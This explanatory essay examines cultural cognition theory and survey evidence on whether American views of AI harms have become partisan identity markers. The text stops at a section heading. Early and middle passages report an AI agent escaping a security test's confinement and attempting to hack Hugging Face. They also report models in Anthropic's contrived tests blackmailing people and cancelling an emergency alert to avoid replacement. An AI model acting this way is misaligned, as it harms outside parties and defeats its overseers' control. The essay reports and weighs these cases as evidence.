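# Group identity and the judgment of evidence about AI harms

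## What it means for a belief about risk to mark a group

An identity marker is an attitude that people treat as a sign of belonging to a group, so changing it hurts a person's standing in the group. Some researchers think that beliefs about certain dangers are identity markers in the United States, and that people judge evidence about those dangers partly by what their group already believes. Climate change is the best-studied case, and artificial intelligence is a newer possible one. The public now hears a good deal of harm evidence, which means any finding that someone offers as a sign that AI causes or could cause harm, such as an incident report, a controlled trial, a safety test or a forecast. If opinions about AI become markers of party or group identity, the same finding could persuade one part of the public but not another.

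An episode from the summer of 2026 suggests what this might look like. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. An AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped the confinement meant to keep a security test off the internet. It then tried to break into Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Cameron (2026) in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. In August, a 91-page report by outside researchers described some 1,200 agents coordinating on message boards they had built for themselves.

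Futrelle (2026) treated the report as close to conclusive in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine *The Nation* with a subtitle telling readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Futrelle quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who felt that the incident was more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". A week later, the conservative site Townhall published Bolt (2026), *AI Experts Say That the ‘Rogue AI’ Scare Was Overblown*, about the same security breaches. Bolt argued that big AI companies stand to gain from the alarm because regulation would benefit them.

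Two columns are too few to show that politics explains the difference, and other people discounted the story on other grounds. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that journalists had uncritically accepted an industry story about how powerful the agents were. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by Marcus (2026) in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" but objected to a viral retelling in which they formed secret civilizations. So a reader can find the evidence weak because they distrust regulators, distrust AI companies, or dislike how people talk about machines.

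### Two accounts of why people disagree about risk

The knowledge-deficit account holds that ordinary people know too little science, or reason too poorly with numbers, to follow what experts have found. If so, better explanation should fix the problem. The rival account, cultural cognition, holds that people form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. On this account, the problem is how a belief would affect someone's standing among friends and colleagues, so explaining the evidence more clearly might change very little.

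Cultural cognition grew out of work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whose 1982 book *Risk and Culture* dealt with American conflicts over pollution and nuclear power. Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* explains that Douglas placed ways of life along two dimensions, "group" and "grid". Group is how much people rely on one another. People expect everybody to fend for themselves where group is weak, and value solidarity where it is strong. Grid is how far social rankings, such as those based on sex, colour, age or office, determine who may do what. High grid goes with a hierarchical outlook and low grid with an egalitarian one.

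Douglas and Wildavsky argued that once a community regards some conduct as dangerous, it has a reason to restrict that conduct and blame the people who engage in it. People committed to a way of life therefore gain when others see danger in what they disapprove of, and lose when others see danger in what they admire. They concluded that people drift toward the perceptions of risk that help their own side. In their account, individualists like commerce and can see that environmental alarm would lead to restrictions on it, so they play the alarm down. Hierarchists take the same alarm as an accusation against the people in charge. Egalitarians with a strong sense of solidarity already suspect industry of producing unjust inequality, so they find it easy to believe that it also pollutes rivers.

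The theory does not predict which dangers people will fight over. Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor who did most to turn it into a research programme, grants that this depends on history, and sees no reason why hierarchists in England and the United States should take the same position on guns. So nobody can use the theory alone to work out which side each group will take on AI. Individualists might dismiss the harms because AI companies are part of commerce and industry, but a hierarchist who cares most about social order could just as easily find the technology alarming.

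### How surveys place people on the two scales

Karl Dake, the first researcher to measure these outlooks, gave each one a separate scale. A person could therefore score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory yields no prediction for such a person. Kahan and colleagues replaced Dake's scales with two continuous ones, running from hierarchy to egalitarianism and from individualism to communitarianism (their word for the solidarity end of "group").

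The full version has 30 statements, and respondents mark how far they agree with each on a four- or six-point scale. Agreeing that "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" counts toward hierarchy, while agreeing that society would be better off with a more equal distribution of wealth counts toward egalitarianism. On the other scale, agreeing that "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money" counts toward individualism, while a communitarian would agree that society must make sure everyone's basic needs are met. Researchers reverse the scores for statements that point the opposite way and combine the answers on each scale, which places each respondent at a point on a two-dimensional map. A short form uses six statements per scale. Its Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related items, with a maximum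 of 1, is 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism.

There are some reasons to be cautious about the scales. Kahan built them with American subjects and suspects they would perform poorly in translation, and Douglas herself remarked on their American feel. The anthropologist Steve Rayner raised a deeper objection, that outlooks belong to institutions and people adopt and drop them as they move between work, home and elsewhere. Kahan doubts this but concedes that nobody has run the experiment that would settle it. The individualism scale also includes statements about government regulation, which overlap with opinions on whether a particular industry needs regulating, so part of any correlation between the scale and views of industrial risk may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

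### What happened when researchers set the accounts against each other

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested both accounts on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. Respondents rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and solved fourteen word problems that measured numeracy, the ability and habit of reasoning correctly with numbers.

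People who knew more science worried very slightly less about climate change. They should have worried more if ignorance explained low concern. Concern had a correlation of −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy, on a range from −1 to 1. Values made a far larger difference. Hierarchical individualists, the people in the top half of both values scales, gave climate change an average of 3.15 out of 10, while egalitarian communitarians, in the bottom half of both, gave it 7.4.

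The gap between the two camps grew with science literacy and numeracy. As the combined measure of both rose, concern increased a little among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). The gap widened in the same way on nuclear power. This counts against one possible defense of the deficit account, that following the group is just a shortcut for people who can't work through the evidence themselves. If that were so, the gap should shrink among the most capable.

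The correlations with ability are small, and a survey taken at one moment can't show that values caused anyone to misread evidence. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments, which Kahan, Peters and colleagues later ran in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*. The quiz also tested general physics and biology, so the result is stronger evidence against the idea that the public is bad at science than against the idea that people haven't heard the particular facts about climate. Not having heard the particular facts could matter a good deal for AI, where they are new and change by the month.

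Cultural outlook also differs from party. The average hierarchical individualist in the sample was an independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was an independent who leaned Democratic. Yet the two groups differed more on climate than political orientation alone would predict even for conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. A poll that records only party could therefore miss part of a cultural divide.

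### Why a mistaken belief can be good for the person who holds it

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Identity-protective cognition is a form of motivated reasoning in which people judge evidence, usually without noticing, so as to keep a belief that their group holds. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, 2017) describes people selectively crediting and dismissing evidence in patterns that match what most of their group believes. According to *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013), people's beliefs of this kind "signify their loyalty to important affinity groups".

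Kahan argues that judging evidence to fit the group's position can serve the individual well. Kahan and colleagues imagine a worker at an oil refinery in Oklahoma City who starts to express anxiety about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who tells colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Each might lose friends, and neither would alter the climate by voting or shopping differently. *Key Insight*, from Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, states that a mistake about climate science has "zero impact" on the risks an ordinary person faces, while a mistake about what one's peers believe can get that person shunned. Someone with more scientific training is better equipped to find support for the group's position, or to explain away what contradicts it.

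When everyone fits their beliefs to those of their friends, society will be slow to agree on evidence that it needs for its own safety. Kahan and colleagues call this a tragedy of the risk-perception commons, after the story of herders who each gain by adding one more cow to a shared pasture and together ruin it.

The argument depends on some premises that may not hold for AI. One is that a person's belief makes no difference to their own safety. That is about right for the danger of an AI takeover, which no single voter can do much about. It is wrong for someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot about a drug dose, or whether to give an agent the company's passwords, since a mistake would affect that person directly. It also fails for legislators and people who run AI laboratories, whose views affect policy. Another premise is that people must actually believe what their group believes,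 when they could perhaps disagree privately and say nothing. Kahan's answer is that people also want to avoid the discomfort of being at odds with their own values, and that the process is mostly unconscious. This is plausible, but the social penalty for dissent would by itself explain only why people keep their disagreement private.

Not every risk starts this process. The Cultural Cognition Project attributes it to a risk's "cultural meaning", roughly whether information gratifies or disappoints a person's hopes about the best way to live. When a risk has no such meaning, people can accept the evidence without losing friends.

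### Disagreement, sorting, dislike and identity

People use "polarized" to mean several different things, which need to be kept separate. A hypothetical proposal to make companies get a licence before they release a powerful AI model can illustrate the differences.

- Disagreement means only that people hold different views. If half of Democrats and half of Republicans favour the licence, the country disagrees about as much as it can, and the partisan gap (the difference between the shares of the two parties' supporters who give the same answer) is zero.
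- Sorting is the process by which people's views on an issue come to line up with their party or their other political views. Suppose that ten years later 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans favour the licence. With parties of equal size the country is still split down the middle, but the gap is now 60 points.
- Affective polarization is dislike of people on the other side, as distinct from disagreement with their views. Two neighbours might both support the licence and still refuse to have dinner together because of how they vote.
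- An identity marker involves a social cost. A Republican engineer who comes round to the licence and doesn't mention it to friends, for fear of what they would think, is treating opposition to it as one.

These can occur separately. For example, sorting can produce a large partisan gap because the two parties' supporters get their news from different places, even if nobody is penalized for changing their mind. A gap in a poll is a reason to look for an identity marker, but we need other evidence to tell whether there is one.

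### Which evidence of harm leaves the most room

Readers who want to avoid a conclusion can dismiss some kinds of evidence more easily than others, and controlled trials are probably the hardest to dismiss. In these trials, a researcher randomly assigns some people to use an AI tool and others to do without it, then compares how they fare. Because the assignment is random, a sceptic can't attribute the result to the sort of people who choose the tool, but can still object that the tool is already out of date or the participants are unusual.

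Incident reports describe something that did happen, but people can still argue about whose fault it was, how bad it was and how often such things occur. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a count by the news site Axios of at least tens of thousands of incidents across OpenAI and other companies, most of them with no known harm in the real world. Alarmed readers can stress the total, while calm readers can stress the lack of known harm. Neither group can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in the same period.

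Safety tests are even more open to interpretation, because researchers construct the situation. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, placed AI models in simulated companies where they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Some resorted to blackmail. In the most extreme version, a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models did so. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic itself called this setup "extremely contrived". The following year, two guests on the same American business programme drew opposite lessons from the study, according to Fox Business's *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, stressed that every model had gone beyond its permissions. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied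 that the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and called the study "irresponsible".

Atkins and Sacks were hardly disputing the facts. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* states that the researchers deliberately closed off the ethical options and knew of no such case in real use. It concludes that current safety training does not reliably prevent the behaviour. Readers disagree about whether a model's conduct when it has no ethical option predicts its conduct when it has one. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests as evidence, and the defence has some merit, since engineers also learn from loading a bridge until it breaks. But the test can't show how often a deployed model will face such a situation, and readers make their own estimates.

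Forecasts leave the most room for group loyalty to affect judgment. Futrelle quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. No trial or incident can confirm such a figure in time to be useful, so readers have little to go on except trust in the forecaster, which is where group loyalty is likely to have the most influence.

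### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to be exact about where readers differ. In terms of odds it runs:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The old odds express a person's prior belief, or how likely they thought a claim was before seeing the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

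Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether AI agents now in use will sometimes break into outside systems unprompted. Ana gives the claim a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, and Ben gives it a 10 percent chance, or 1 to 9. Both read an incident report and agree that it is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Ana's odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent, and Ben's become 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. Although they gave the report the same weight and revised their beliefs correctly, Ana now thinks the claim is very likely and Ben still thinks it is probably false.

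Carl also starts at 10 percent, but belongs to a circle that laughs at people who worry about AI. Without noticing, Carl decides the report would have looked much the same whether or not the claim was true. That makes the likelihood ratio 1, so Carl stays at 10 percent. Carl's wish to keep a conclusion has changed the weight Carl gives to the evidence, which is how identity-protective cognition appears in the formula. Someone with no group to protect might also arrive at a ratio near 1 by sincerely believing that AI companies exaggerate such incidents for publicity. Researchers still dispute how much of what looks like bias is really this kind of difference in starting beliefs.

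## Measuring whether attitudes toward AI have become partisan

Researchers can use survey data to check in four ways whether an attitude toward AI has become an identity marker. The easiest is to track the partisan gap over time. The second is to test whether people's answers to separate AI questions go together, and whether the resulting set of opinions lines up with party. The third is to test whether the gap is wider among people who follow politics closely, since they are the most likely to know what their side is supposed to think. The fourth and hardest is to ask whether people dislike those who hold the other view, or expect their friends to think less of them for changing their own. Only the fourth check comes close to measuring the social penalty that makes an opinion a marker, but American polls provide much more information about the first.

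### The size of the gap and its trend

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has changed little since. It was 52 percent in June 2026, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

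The parties moved a good deal while the total stayed flat. Republicans were the more worried party at first, as Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported. Their figures imply that 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited in 2023, a gap of 13 points. The gap was probably about as wide in 2021, when the figure was 31 percent for Democrats and 37 percent for all adults. By June 2025 it had closed, with Republicans at 50 percent and Democrats at 51. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as belonging to it.)

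That tie could mean that AI had stopped dividing the parties, or that Pew had polled just as the parties' trend lines crossed. Some later polls suggest that they crossed. In spring 2026, YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, a gap of nine points. Three weeks later, YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) put the gap at five points (71 percent against 66). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a gap of 22 points (76 percent against 54) in the AP-NORC Center's late September poll of 2,140 adults.

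Because the pollsters used different panels and different wording, their results don't establish that the gap more than doubled over the summer of the OpenAI incident. Even YouGov's own figure for Democrats fell six points in three weeks between two similar questions. Establishing a trend would require asking comparable samples the same question.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania repeated its questions in 2026. It interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March, then 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. The percentages below are from the second round, reported in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They are the shares who expect AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years, except in the first and fourth rows.

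| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Negative for the environment | 58 | 37 | 21 |
| Negative for jobs | 66 | 50 | 16 |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 69 | 54 | 15 |
| Negative for education and skills | 46 | 33 | 13 |
| Negative for the accuracy of online news | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Negative for children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |
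| Negative for privacy and data security | 74 | 65 | 9 |
| Negative for the United States overall | 41 | 36 | 5 |

Sampling error affects a gap more than it affects either party's figure alone. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the margins of error for the two parties, the margin for the difference between them is:

√(*m*₁² + *m*₂²)

The survey included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. After accounting for Annenberg's weighting, the margin of error on the last question is about 5 points for each party and about 7 points for the gap between them. The five-point gap on that question could therefore be due to sampling error, though the 22-point gap on regulation is too large for that.

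The gaps are widest on regulation and the environment, which divided the parties long before people used chatbots. In the first round, there was no gap on medical research, where 57 percent of each party expected AI to help. A good part of the partisan gap on AI may therefore reflect older disagreements about regulation and the environment. The shift in opinion about data centres also doesn't look very partisan. In four months, opposition to building them nearby rose 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

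Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) call AI "not a polarized issue" in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison report. They surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and asked how risky AI would be for society. About 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans chose one of the top two answers out of five. The parties were equally close on benefits, at 27 and 29 percent. The description fits these broad questions, but Democrats were ten points more supportive of federal funding for AI research. The survey also predates the 2026 polls that show wider gaps.

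The word "bipartisan" causes some confusion because people use it both when majorities of each party agree and when the two parties give the same answer equally often. In Annenberg's spring survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both are majorities, but they are 24 points apart, and ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* still described the parties as sharing the view "in roughly equal measure". According to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026 wanted new regulations and thought that neither Congress nor the Trump administration took the risks seriously enough. That overall majority is also compatible with either a large or a small partisan gap.

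### Party compared with other divisions

Attitudes toward AI differ much more by use than by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. This 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties. Differences in use can't explain the partisan gap, since almost equal shares of Democrats (20 percent) and Republicans (19 percent) had not used AI that month.

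Younger people were also more pessimistic, with 47 percent of those under 30 expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country, against 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Axios has suggested that some of the Democrats' growing scepticism reflects young people's anxieties, because younger voters lean left. But age probably explains only a small part of the partisan gap. If the share of people under 30 were ten points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and the share aged 65 and over ten points lower, the 17-point difference between the age groups would widen the partisan gap by only 1.7 points.

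Sex, education and income divide people less on how dangerous AI is than on whether to support it. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 51 percent of women and 45 percent of men put the risk to society in the top two categories, while people with and without college degrees gave nearly identical answers. On industry funding for AI research the differences were much larger:

- 60 percent of men supported it, and 45 percent of women.
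- 61 percent of people with a four-year degree supported it, and 39 percent of people who had not gone beyond high school.
- 68 percent of people with household incomes of $200,000 or more supported it, and 46 percent of those below $35,000.
- 57 percent of Democrats supported it, and 53 percent of Republicans.

A Fox News poll found a similar pattern in December 2025. Majorities in every group favoured a cautious approach to AI, but women, Democrats and voters under 30 were more likely to favour it than men, Republicans and voters over 65.

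The size of a gap between Democrats and Republicans isn't enough to rule out ordinary causes other than party loyalty. If a woman worries about AI, for example, we usually wouldn't attribute it to loyalty to other women, since she may have a different job or a different experience of technology. Differences between groups can also reverse quickly. In 2021, younger Americans saw more benefit in AI than older ones did, but now they are more pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) notes that concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years after 2021, while among younger adults it is still rising.

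### When the question is really about somebody else

Some partisan gaps on AI depend on who is in power. In 2024, while Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Donald Trump in office, the figures were 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The most likely explanation is that people were rating the administration. Anderson and Bishop reported that in a March 2025 survey, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI and a third trusted the European Union, while 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States and 54 percent trusted the EU. Democrats' greater trust in the EU is unlikely to have come from something they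 had learned about AI.

The change in opinion about companies is harder to explain this way, because the companies didn't change hands. In 2024, 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats lacked confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. In 2026 the figures were 53 and 65 percent. The parties also diverged in the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual rating of the reputations of well-known American companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X.

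Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of one point. It should have gained if Republicans had come to like AI companies in general, but suffered if they were following the White House, because it had angered the administration by refusing to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The two effects may have cancelled out. It may also be that fewer people have a firm opinion of Anthropic, since 44 percent of Americans use ChatGPT and only 6 percent use Claude (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

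One small poll illustrates how much the results depend on the question asked. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports, on a single page, the results of an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, 2026. It doesn't name the polling firm, so readers can't check the firm's record, and it deserves less weight than the other surveys here. Its advantage is that it asked the same people several kinds of question.

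Opinion on Trump's handling of AI policy looks deeply partisan. Four percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of it, while 86 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans disapproved. But the two groups seem to agree on their own priorities for AI. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety over innovation, and sampling error alone could produce a gap of about that size.

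The same share of Democrats (4 percent) approved of Trump's performance overall as approved of his performance on AI, so for them the AI question added no information. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of him overall but only 40 percent approved of him on AI, and another 42 percent weren't sure. If 73 percent of Republicans put safety first and 42 percent believe that Trump puts innovation first, then at least 15 percent must hold both opinions, because the two shares add up to 115 percent. These people disagree with what they take to be their president's priority, and they told a pollster so. That is some evidence against the idea that Republicans already treat enthusiasm for AI as a test of loyalty, although disagreeing in an anonymous online survey has no consequences.

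Annenberg's spring survey has a similar problem. It asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) treats this 65-point gap as a sign of relatively low polarization because it was the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The comparison between issues is fair, but a question that names Harris and Trump would produce an enormous gap on almost any issue.

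Pollsters disagree about which party has the advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, which covers a survey of 1,074 likely voters in September 2026, gives the Democrats a "significant advantage". A week later AP-NORC found a near tie among all adults, with 23 percent trusting the Democrats more, 21 percent trusting the Republicans more and 39 percent trusting neither. Likely voters differ from the general public, and offering "neither" as an answer tends to reduce both parties' totals. The 39 percent is perhaps the most useful number, because it shows that neither party has yet established itself as the one people trust on AI.

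### Whether opinions about AI form a package

When an issue has become part of party identity, a person's answer to one question about it usually predicts their answers to others. Opinions about AI are correlated to some degree. In Annenberg's spring survey, 83 percent of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43 percent of those who expected it to be very positive. That 40-point difference is much larger than the difference between the parties. We would also expect such a difference without any politics, since people who foresee harm have a reason to want rules.

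People can agree that AI is dangerous and still divide by party over what to give up to reduce the danger. In a Politico poll of September 2026, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). Trump's voters put particular weight on staying ahead of China. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans and Democrats gave equal priority to keeping AI under human control, but Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

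In *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues tested more directly whether attitudes toward AI come in packages. In November 2023 they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians through YouGov, asking what AI would do to prices, product quality, wages and hiring, and whether it would assist workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by their whole pattern of answers, without using their age, income or party.

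The method assumes that the public consists of a few types of people, and that nobody can observe directly which type a person is. Each type has its own probability of giving each answer. For answers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the model is:

P(*a*₁, *a*₂, …) = Σₖ *s*ₖ × P(*a*₁ | *k*) × P(*a*₂ | *k*) × …

Here *s*ₖ is the share of the public that belongs to type *k*, and P(*a*₁ | *k*) is the chance that someone of that type gives answer *a*₁. A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that best reproduce the answers people gave. Researchers repeat this with two types, three types and so on, and choose the number that fits the answers well without adding unnecessary types. They can then estimate each respondent's most probable type.

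Borwein and colleagues settled on four types of people, which Magistro (2026) describes in *Mapping the Mindsets*: complementers, who see AI as a tool that makes workers more capable; substituters, who expect it to replace workers; skeptics, who doubt it will have the predicted effects; and uncertains. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred government policies that delay job losses, while the more optimistic preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. People's types also predicted how they voted, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that beliefs about AI already followed party lines and that politicians could easily exploit the division.

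This is the best evidence that beliefs about AI had started to sort, but it has limits. A single survey can show that beliefs line up with party, but not that they are moving closer together, although Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes voters as "already sorting themselves". Latent class analysis will also divide people into types even if their opinions vary smoothly. The substituters' favoured policies don't belong to one American party either. They were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI and taxes on automation, which sound left-wing, and also restrictions on immigration, which sound right-wing. Someone who fears for their job might well want all three. The survey is also three years old and predates the reversal in which Democrats became the more distrustful party.

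O’Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in 2021 about the cultural values described in the previous section. They adapted Kahan's questions to measure individualism and egalitarianism, and added scales for general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. They fitted a set of linked regressions in which demographics and values could both affect how much people expected to benefit from AI and what they wanted done about it. Allowing values to have an effect raised the share of variation the model explained from 13 to 27 percent for expected personal benefit, and from 8 to 20 percent for support for government regulation.

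The direction of these effects doesn't fit the usual cultural conflict over technology, although the effects seem to strongly support cultural cognition. Individualists tend to favour many technologies that egalitarians distrust. With AI, people who were more individualist or more egalitarian both tended to expect more benefit. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have hoped that automated systems would weaken unfair hierarchies. Political ideology didn't correspond to a consistent position for or against AI either. Conservatives were more hesitant about using AI in general and less willing to let the government regulate it, but more supportive of using it for predictive policing and autonomous weapons.

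Some of the increase in explained variation is also less impressive than it looks, because one statement on the technology scale, "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", is very close to a question about AI itself. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also analysed individualism and egalitarianism separately, so we can't tell from the study whether the combinations that mattered for climate change, such as hierarchical individualism, matter for AI.

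There is less evidence from outside the United States. Concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. In Canada, *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to assist workers and favoured long-term policies, while the public was more likely to expect AI to replace workers and wanted protection against short-term harm. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups. So in some places the important division over AI could be between officeholders and voters, and a survey comparing only parties would miss it.

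### Whether the gap widens among the attentive

People who rarely follow politics may not know that their party has a position on AI. If party loyalty is shaping opinion, the gap should therefore be wider among people who pay attention. A researcher can test this with a regression:

concern = *a* + *b* × party + *c* × attention + *d* × (party × attention)

With party coded 0 for Republicans and 1 for Democrats, *b* is the partisan gap among people who pay no attention to politics, and *d* is how much the gap grows with each step up in attention. If *d* is close to zero, attentive and inattentive people are about equally divided by party.

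The published tables from the 2026 polls don't allow this calculation, because they divide respondents by party or by attention but not by both at once. Annenberg did ask how much people had heard about AI, and in the summer 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount. But this is a poor measure of how closely people follow politics, since a programmer might read about new models every morning without knowing what either party thinks of them. The calculation requires individual responses and a question about political news.

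A positive result would still have more than one possible explanation, because attentive Democrats and Republicans may have learned different facts about AI from different news sources. Different news sources might also explain the widening gap that Kahan and colleagues found on climate change.

Another sign is whether people give the same answer twice. Annenberg compared the answers of people who took both of its surveys, about four months apart. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for local data centres, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Random answers would give a correlation near zero, so these are real opinions. But many people changed their answers, and we would expect more stability if changing one's mind carried a social cost. Some of the change is error in how people pick an answer on a five-point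 scale.

### Whether people dislike the other side

Pollsters usually measure dislike of a group by asking people to rate it on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), or by asking how they would feel if a member of the group married into their family. Pollsters could ask the same questions about people who use AI every day, or people who want to halt its development. The surveys described above cover attitudes toward the technology, the companies, the regulators and the politicians, but they contain no ratings of ordinary people on the other side of the argument. The closest measure they contain is company reputation. John Gerzema, the chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios that "cultural fault lines" were forming over whether AI is a benefactor or a "broligarchy", a mocking word for rule by rich men in technology. But people can despise technology executives without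 disliking a neighbour who uses ChatGPT.

Even direct ratings could mislead, because a Republican who hears about somebody campaigning against AI may assume that person is a Democrat and rate them coldly for their party rather than their opinion. To separate the two, researchers would need to describe people whose party and view of AI vary independently, including a Republican who wants strict rules and a Democrat who wants none. If Republicans feel as warmly toward a fellow Republican who wants strict rules as toward one who doesn't, the opinion isn't lowering their ratings of people in their own party.

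It would also help to ask Republicans whether their friends would think less of them for supporting stricter rules on AI, and what share of other Republicans they believe support such rules. By Annenberg's summer figures, 58 percent of Republicans think the government has done too little, so a Republican who said so openly would be in the majority of the party. But if most of them wrongly assume that other Republicans disagree, they might keep quiet anyway.

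## What turns a technical risk into a party issue

Most of the dangers that scientists study never divide the public by party or culture. *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2016) points out that no large group in the United States is agitated about medical X-rays, mad cow disease or the magnetic fields around power lines. The risks that divide people also differ from country to country. Genetically modified food bitterly divides people in France, while most Americans eat it without knowing. Nuclear power frightened Americans in the 1980s, yet it became France's main source of electricity and a matter of national pride. The technology is much the same in both countries, so its physical dangers can't explain the difference.

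The Zika paper offers a reason why groups normally agree about risks. Nobody can check all the science they depend on, so people learn whom to trust from those around them. Different groups usually pass on much the same advice, since a group that regularly misled its members about dangers wouldn't last long. On this view, following one's group ordinarily leads people toward the evidence, and groups divide only when some outside event sets them against each other. The paper proposes "culturally antagonistic memes" as the cause. These are inflammatory arguments that members of one group use to stigmatize another, and they tie a position on a risk to a picture of the sort of person who holds it.

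### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted diseases

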